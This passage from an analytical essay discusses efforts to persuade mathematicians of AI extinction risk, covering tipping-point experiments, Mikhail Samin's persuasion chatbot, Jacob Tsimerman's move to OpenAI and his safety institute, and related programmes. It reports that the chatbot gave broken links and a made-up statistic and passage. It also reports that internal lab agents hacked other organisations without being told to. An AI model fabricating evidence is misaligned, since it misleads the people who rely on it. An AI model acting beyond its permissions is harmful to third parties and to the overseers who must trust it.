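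Centola and three colleagues later tested how large a minority must be to change a group's behaviour, in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They recruited 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. Pairs of members looked at a photograph of a face and each proposed a name for it, earning money if they matched and losing money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. When confederates made up about 25 per cent or more of a group, between 72 and 100 per cent of the other members ended up using the new name. Smaller minorities failed to change the convention.

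A quarter of 50,000 mathematicians is 12,500 people, while the July author's 1 in 20 is 2,500. But a mathematician deals mostly with a department or a field. The 2,500 convinced people would make up only 5% of each department or field if they were spread evenly, but they could make up a quarter of the mathematicians in a group of departments that employs 10,000 in total.

The 25 per cent figure is not a general law, and Centola and colleagues expected the threshold to vary with the setting. Nobody in their experiment cared which name won, and everyone earned money by agreeing with their partner. Mathematicians care about their careers, and a frontier lab pays them well whatever their colleagues think. The confederates also never wavered, whereas a person who puts the risk at 6 per cent may not mention it again. The result makes it plausible that a determined minority can change what is normal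 in a group, but it doesn't show how many mathematicians that would take.

### A chatbot in place of a colleague

A chatbot could hold far more conversations than a human persuader has time for. The most direct attempt so far is Mikhail Samin's chatbot, which argues that AI could kill everyone. In *We’ve automated x-risk-pilling people*, published in October 2025, Samin called about a third of the chatbot's answers "basically perfect". Samin thinks it works best when visitors state their real reasons for disagreeing.

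The ratings from the tool's early users are a weak basis for hope, as Samin partly acknowledged. A later update showed how much the ratings depended on the audience. Visitors who came through advertisements gave a higher average rating than visitors overall, and the overall average fell after Samin posted about the tool on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already knew the arguments. A commenter added that a perfect score doesn't mean anyone will act differently.

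A more serious complaint came from a forum member called titotal, who had asked the chatbot about expert opinion. None of the links in its reply worked. When titotal looked up one of the papers, it contained neither the 69 per cent figure nor the passage the chatbot had attributed to it. titotal called the tool a "lying propaganda bot". Samin answered that a notice on the page warned of invented links, that the made-up number resembled real ones, and that nobody had designed the chatbot to fabricate evidence. In the same exchanges, the chatbot had told titotal that most machine-learning researchers don't expect AI to kill everyone. Samin wrote that questions about expert opinion were rare, because nearly all conversations were about the arguments.

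Samin is probably right that the invention was unintended, but a reader who relies on it is still misled, and mathematicians are likely to look up the references. A persuader could avoid much of the problem by having the chatbot quote only from a fixed set of documents that a person has checked.

Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked whether the same method could persuade people of false claims, such as invented dangers of vaccines. Samin replied that the method depended on being right, because the chatbot made valid arguments. But Samin also kept the chatbot's instructions secret, for fear that someone could change them to argue for anything. There would be little reason for that fear if the method worked only for true claims. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, AI could promote false beliefs too, but less well when held to accurate statements, which suggests that the method depends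 partly on being right. Samin could test this by building a second, equally well-prepared chatbot to argue that the risk is negligible, and randomly assigning visitors to one or the other.

A chatbot also does nothing to break the silence among colleagues. Someone it convinces learns nothing about what their colleagues think, and it can't sit beside them in a department meeting. Whether it helps depends on what would have happened otherwise, as Tappin argues about chatbots in general in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* A mathematician with no worried colleagues may get to discuss objections they would never otherwise have discussed. But one who would otherwise have talked to the July author loses the part of that exchange most likely to lead to a second conversation.

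Anyone can build such a tool, including people with opposing views. The branching model has no term for truth, so cheap and persuasive machines could push *r* above 1 for false beliefs as easily as for true ones. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes how this might favour whichever ideologies spread most aggressively, while people avoid ideas that don't match their own for fear that someone else's AI will manipulate them. Mathematicians would then have good reason to ignore a stranger's chatbot, and might listen only to colleagues they already trusted.

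## What persuaded mathematicians do next, and what can go wrong

Hobbhahn found that academics who agreed about the danger from AI seldom changed their work, and the July author doesn't say what any of the twenty colleagues did afterwards. Jacob Tsimerman did change his work, very publicly, by taking the kind of job that the July author wanted mathematicians to turn down.

### Tsimerman's route to OpenAI

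Tsimerman told an interviewer in 2026, "I think there's a good chance AI will lead to human extinction." The interview appeared in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, according to 量子位's news report on his Fields Medal, *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026). He said he would support a total pause in AI development but doubted it would happen. Since AI was going ahead, he thought people should stay close to it and learn to live with it, or risk being left behind. He presented his guess that AI might prove theorems better than people within two years as a separate belief.

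The second belief explains why he stopped taking graduate students. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he worried that a student who began a conventional project now might be preparing for a career that would not exist. *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026) reports that he stopped taking only students who weren't engaging with AI. Someone who thought AI was safe could have made either decision. His turn to safety research has more to do with the first belief. He told Quanta Magazine that mathematicians could study how systems of AI agents behave and prove that they won't act in unintended ways, because with stakes like these "we need a very high level of assurance".

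Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* says his concern grew over about a decade as neural networks became more powerful, and doesn't credit any conversation with changing his mind. Andrew Critch, his co-author on the taxonomy of extinction scenarios, is an old friend who works on AI, so a trusted colleague may have persuaded him, as the July author's theory would predict. But the friendship could have mattered only later, once both were already worried.

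At the press conference after the medal ceremony, someone asked the four winners what they would do next. According to Cohen, Tsimerman said, "I'll be starting a position at OpenAI." He took leave from the University of Toronto for the job. TOE (2026), a podcast that interviewed him ten days after the medal, describes his departure from academia as temporary and says he was grieving over it.

Fear of extinction may not be the whole explanation. Tsimerman told Quanta Magazine that when he is deep in a problem, "you just want to win". As a teenager he gave up olympiads after a perfect score because he thought he could only spoil his record. By July 2026 he had won the biggest prize in mathematics and expected machines to overtake him at the part of mathematics he enjoyed most. He might have looked for something new even with a p(doom) of zero. So even in the best-documented case, it is hard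 to say how much of what he did came from his belief about the risk.

### A safety researcher in the right place, or a famous name for OpenAI

BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reports that Tsimerman considers AI safety the most important question today and told the Toronto Star that he could do most about it at a machine-learning lab. The practical case for working at a lab is strong. Labs have models that outsiders can't examine, and in the weeks before he announced his new job, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their internal agents had hacked other organisations without being told to. A researcher who wants to understand why an agent did that needs access to it. Tsimerman continued to favour restraint after announcing the job. Five days later, he publicly welcomed an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked for American infrastructure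 to pause or slow AI development.

The move also drew harsh criticism, according to Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik*. BetaKit quotes the machine-learning professor Luca Ambrogioni, who joked about the wasted talent by comparing it to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager". A more serious complaint is that a company in the race to build superintelligence can now point to a Fields medallist on its safety team. tasmin's argument that AI companies depend on mathematicians for prestige applies whatever the mathematician's motives. His choice also makes it harder to dissuade others, because a colleague who hears "don't go to OpenAI" can reply that the most famous mathematician worried about AI went there.

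Six weeks after the announcement, Tsimerman launched the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) outside the company. In *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, Hemmadi (2026) reports that he would be its scientific director and that it plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also funded the eight-week debate between forecasters, provided an initial $10 million. With 30 professors, that would be about $333,000 each for one semester, so the money presumably has to cover several semesters.

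Be Giant describes MAISI as unaffiliated with any company and says its first full research semester begins in January 2027. MAISI will publish lecture notes and blog posts when peer review would be too slow, and Tsimerman says it would be "thrilled to be scooped". Neither article explains how he will divide his time between MAISI and OpenAI.

MAISI weakens the charge that he merely lent OpenAI his name, since it gives mathematicians a way to work on safety without joining a lab. But Hemmadi also says the visitors will learn from and work with the people who build the most advanced models, and a semester of that could easily lead to a job offer. The best test of the two readings will be where the first thirty professors are working a year later, and whether they are working on safety or capabilities.

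### Asking people to stay away or to join in

The July author thought it would be "much much easier" to talk academics out of joining labs than to direct them into alignment research. The reason given in *mathematicians are feeling the doom* is that many of those considering lab jobs have never heard the basic case for existential risk. Refusing an offer also takes a single decision, while alignment research can take years of retraining. The commenter who preferred to offer people a positive vision argued that "what to do" is psychologically easier to take in than "what not to do". Both could be right, since refusing a job may be easy to do but hard to ask of someone.

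The same commenter thought AI was an especially bad subject on which to ask people to hold back. People disagree about what the problem is, and they want to believe that if they are working on it, "it'll go better instead of worse". They may fall for the politician's syllogism: something must be done, this is something, therefore this must be done. That reasoning is most dangerous when harmful work is much easier to speed up than useful work, as the commenter thinks it is in AI.

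The commenter also conceded that joining a lab makes more sense for someone who thinks the main problem is misuse. This matters for the July author's measure of success, because a colleague could put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent, blame it entirely on terrorists and dictators, and conclude that a responsible company needs good people. To talk that colleague out of the job, a persuader would have to show that the systems themselves are dangerous, which Gates's interviewees and Hobbhahn's academics found harder to believe than the danger of misuse.

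Many mathematicians can follow the advice "don't help them build it" without giving anything up, because no lab has offered them a job. It is much harder for younger mathematicians to follow, since many of them are now less likely to stay in academia and may need another income. A persuader who can name another employer is therefore in a much better position than one who can only say no, and recruiting people for other jobs may be the easiest way to dissuade them from joining a lab.

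Some requests don't involve a career. One participant in the thread suggested voting against AI data centres because of the risk of extinction and persuading one other person to do the same. In a more ambitious version, the second person also has to want to persuade a third. This version has an *r* of 1 in the branching model, the point at which the spread stops dying out by itself. Such requests require very little of a mathematician, though opposing a data centre in one town may only move it to another.

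### Turning safety into mathematics

Recruiters have long hoped to persuade mathematicians by offering them good problems. The commenter who recalled MIRI's mathematical approach described an attempt to divide alignment into "fun little" pieces for mathematicians, though this is one person's memory, not MIRI's own account. In *mathematicians are feeling the doom*, a second commenter, who had been away from the field for a couple of years, said alignment is more of a philosophical problem than the mathematical one people might take it for. That commenter doubted that anyone could point newcomers to the parts that matter, and thought that even three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would not come close to a solution.

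Someone else asked whether a puzzle had ever drawn in a person who was unpersuaded by the general argument at first but later accepted it, or whether one had led to clearly useful work. The thread contains no example of either.

The most detailed objection, which a working mathematician in the thread shared, is that the problems are usually too hard or too vague. Proofs about arbitrary computer programs, for example, are too hard because programs vary so much that most general questions about them are hopeless. Researchers make progress only on programs with enough structure to reason about. FairBot, a short program designed for the purpose, has that structure, but a large neural network doesn't.

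"Counterlogicals" are an example of the second. A program deciding whether to cooperate has to consider what would happen if it did and if it didn't. But its code determines its answer, so one of those possibilities is a mathematical contradiction, like 7 × 8 being 57. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so there is no sensible answer to what would happen if it were true. Someone has to decide what a good answer would look like before anyone can prove theorems about such cases. The commenter did not think this impossible, but said the problems need a form that researchers can solve without losing "all their relevance to AI".

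Cryptography offers an encouraging precedent. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a non-profit whose founders include cryptographers, argues that their field repeatedly turned vague ideas into precise definitions and then built working methods on them. It says that definitions and methods develop together, and that an impossibility proof can show that researchers posed the problem badly. This is a good reply to the complaint about vagueness, but it is less convincing about difficulty, because cryptographers design the systems they prove things about, while nobody designs the inner workings of a trained neural network. RESI proposes building future systems so that people can analyse their guarantees in advance, which would require AI companies to adopt its designs.

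Lionel Levine was already making the case to mathematicians in October 2024, when he gave a talk at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge on how they could help AI fulfil its promise and avoid its "great peril". He used Activated Random Walk, a model from probability theory, to show what language models could and couldn't do. The problem collection he announced in the July thread offers a wide choice, with eight research agendas. Even if half of its problems turn out to be vague or hopeless, plenty will remain, but a newcomer can't easily tell which ones to avoid.

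AI itself may soon solve many of the tractable problems. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how Resolution, an AI safety start-up, had AI agents write a computer-checked proof of resolution of singularities, a deep theorem about smoothing the sharp points and crossings of geometric shapes. Resolution wants to use it to study how the geometry of a neural network's errors affects what the network learns. One researcher worked out a 112-page plan with the agents, which then wrote about 600,000 lines of Lean in roughly a week. The computing cost an estimated $135,000.

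That makes the mathematical approach to safety look more practical and recruiting mathematicians look less urgent. If Tsimerman is right about the next two years, a professor who retrains as an alignment researcher may finish just as machines take over the proofs. Humans would then be left to decide which definitions capture what people care about, which is the part of the work that the sceptical commenters consider least like mathematics.

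### Where a convinced colleague could go

By the end of 2026, a persuader could suggest several places outside the frontier labs, besides MAISI:

- **A course.** The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* ran in Toronto from September to December 2026, with room for 60 students. It was free for those at the institute's sponsoring and affiliated universities and cost others 500 Canadian dollars.
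- **A postdoctoral job.** The Fields Institute's *Centre for Mathematical AI* has advertised two-year fellowships in the same subject, with an organisation called Principles of Intelligence.
- **A grant.** ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, from a British research agency, lists 15 projects with budgets of up to £500,000 each. One concerns getting AI systems to reveal what they know, and another concerns checking the safety of hardware.
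- **A visit.** The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety* announced a two-month programme for late 2025, which means that something of this kind existed before the July author's colleagues asked.

These programmes don't require anyone to believe in extinction risk from AI. Sydney's announcement says that people's limited understanding of neural networks makes the risks of rapid adoption hard to assess. A colleague who finds p(doom) ridiculous could sign up and do useful work, so recruiting mathematicians doesn't always require persuading them first. Tsimerman (2026) took a similar line with the general public in his December essay, *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, whose title presents the problem as one mathematicians can work on.

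However, the course, the first MAISI semester and the British projects together have room for little more than a hundred people, counting one newcomer per project. One in 20 of the profession would be 2,500 mathematicians, enough to fill 83 semesters at MAISI. A mathematician leaving a postdoc for safety work reported in the July thread that Resolution's learning-theory team had stopped taking applications because it had too many. If private persuasion succeeded on the scale the author imagined, most of the people it convinced would have no safety job to go to, and could mainly refuse lab work or speak up.

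### Harm to the people in the conversation

Many would-be persuaders worry about **losing standing**. The commenter from a technology company's AI lab committed a faux pas by raising the subject at lunch, but nobody in the July thread reports losing a job or a collaborator. In 2025, Tsimerman put his name to a paper about the death of all humanity, and the following January the president of the International Mathematical Union emailed him about the Fields Medal, but few people have mathematical results like his to protect them. A hiring committee can also pass over a postdoc without giving a reason, so this kind of harm would be hard to document even if it were common.

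**Pressure on students** is the risk a persuader can do most to reduce. No student has reported feeling coerced, but one who turns down a well-paid job on a supervisor's advice alone loses out if the supervisor is wrong. Silence can also harm students, because a supervisor who expects a student's planned career to vanish and doesn't say so lets the student enter it unwarned. It seems reasonable for supervisors to state their view once, recommend a good sceptic as well, and send the student to someone else for advice on whether to take the job.

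People can also feel cornered by a question from an equal. One participant in the thread asked another whether they would work on enhancing human intelligence and, if not, why not. The other refused to answer, having decided in advance to ignore such questions because otherwise anyone who tried to solve one problem would seem obliged to consider every related one.

**Distress** is already common, but private persuasion didn't cause most of it, since the July author's colleagues were mainly afraid for their careers. A conversation about extinction gives them something larger to fear as well. Those who see no way to respond may deny the problem, which would spare them distress but defeat the purpose of the conversation. The author accepted another participant's offer to discuss how to make these confrontations "more wholesome". A persuader can also reduce the risk by having a course or reading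 group to suggest, and by postponing the conversation if a colleague is already struggling.

**A bad first conversation** might put a senior mathematician off for good. Arkose suspected that funders feared this. The conspiracy experiments modestly support the fear: people who had already heard weak counterarguments were somewhat harder to persuade. But Gowers, a Fields medallist, argued at length with Yudkowsky and still went on to read IABIED and agree to advise MAISI. One case can't settle the question, but his suggests that an unsuccessful conversation is often recoverable.

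A subtler problem is that private claims can **escape criticism**. A reader could challenge the July author's public remark about amateurs and their theorems, but a friend who heard it over coffee might just have repeated it to others. Persuaders can fix much of this by emailing their main claims to the colleague afterwards and inviting the colleague to show the email to the most sceptical person they know.

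### Whether more converts would help

These risks all fall on individuals, but a commenter on *mathematicians are feeling the doom* argued that newcomers could also harm the whole effort by making the field of AI safety worse at choosing what to do. In the commenter's view, people with good strategic judgement saw the danger first and joined early. Those who join later have worse judgement on average, so the field's average falls as awareness grows. The commenter contrasted what someone understands who goes to OpenAI without spending five minutes thinking about extinction with what a person needs to know to avoid doing harm.

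The July author agreed that average judgement was probably falling but doubted that it mattered, because people with technical skill usually defer to a few others with better strategic sense. To illustrate the disagreement, suppose 100 people with an average judgement of 8 out of 10 are joined by 300 who average 4. The overall average falls to 5, but if one newcomer in ten is as good as the founders, the field also gains 30 excellent people. Whether the field is better off depends on whether the other 270 follow good advice or can do damage by themselves.

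The commenter replied that even the early people were not especially competent. As evidence, they cited the distinction between legible and illegible safety problems, which nobody had written down until late 2025. Company leaders and governments can recognise a legible problem, so they are likely to hold back a system until someone solves it. They may release a system with illegible problems because they don't notice them. Solving a legible problem can therefore bring forward the release of a system that still has illegible ones. A mathematician on a lab's safety team could do excellent work on legible problems and still leave less time to solve the others.

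Nobody has shown that the arrival of mathematicians has lowered the quality of decisions in AI safety, so in their case the objection is conjecture. The closest the thread comes to a real example is Elon Musk. One commenter considers him heavily biased towards taking action and, in some sense, responsible for about a quarter of what frontier labs do. Musk helped to found OpenAI in 2015, partly out of fear of what AI might become, and later founded a competitor, xAI. His influence on the labs is harmful only if they have made catastrophe more likely, which he would dispute. He was also worried about AI long before most researchers were, so his case is a poor argument for blaming latecomers.
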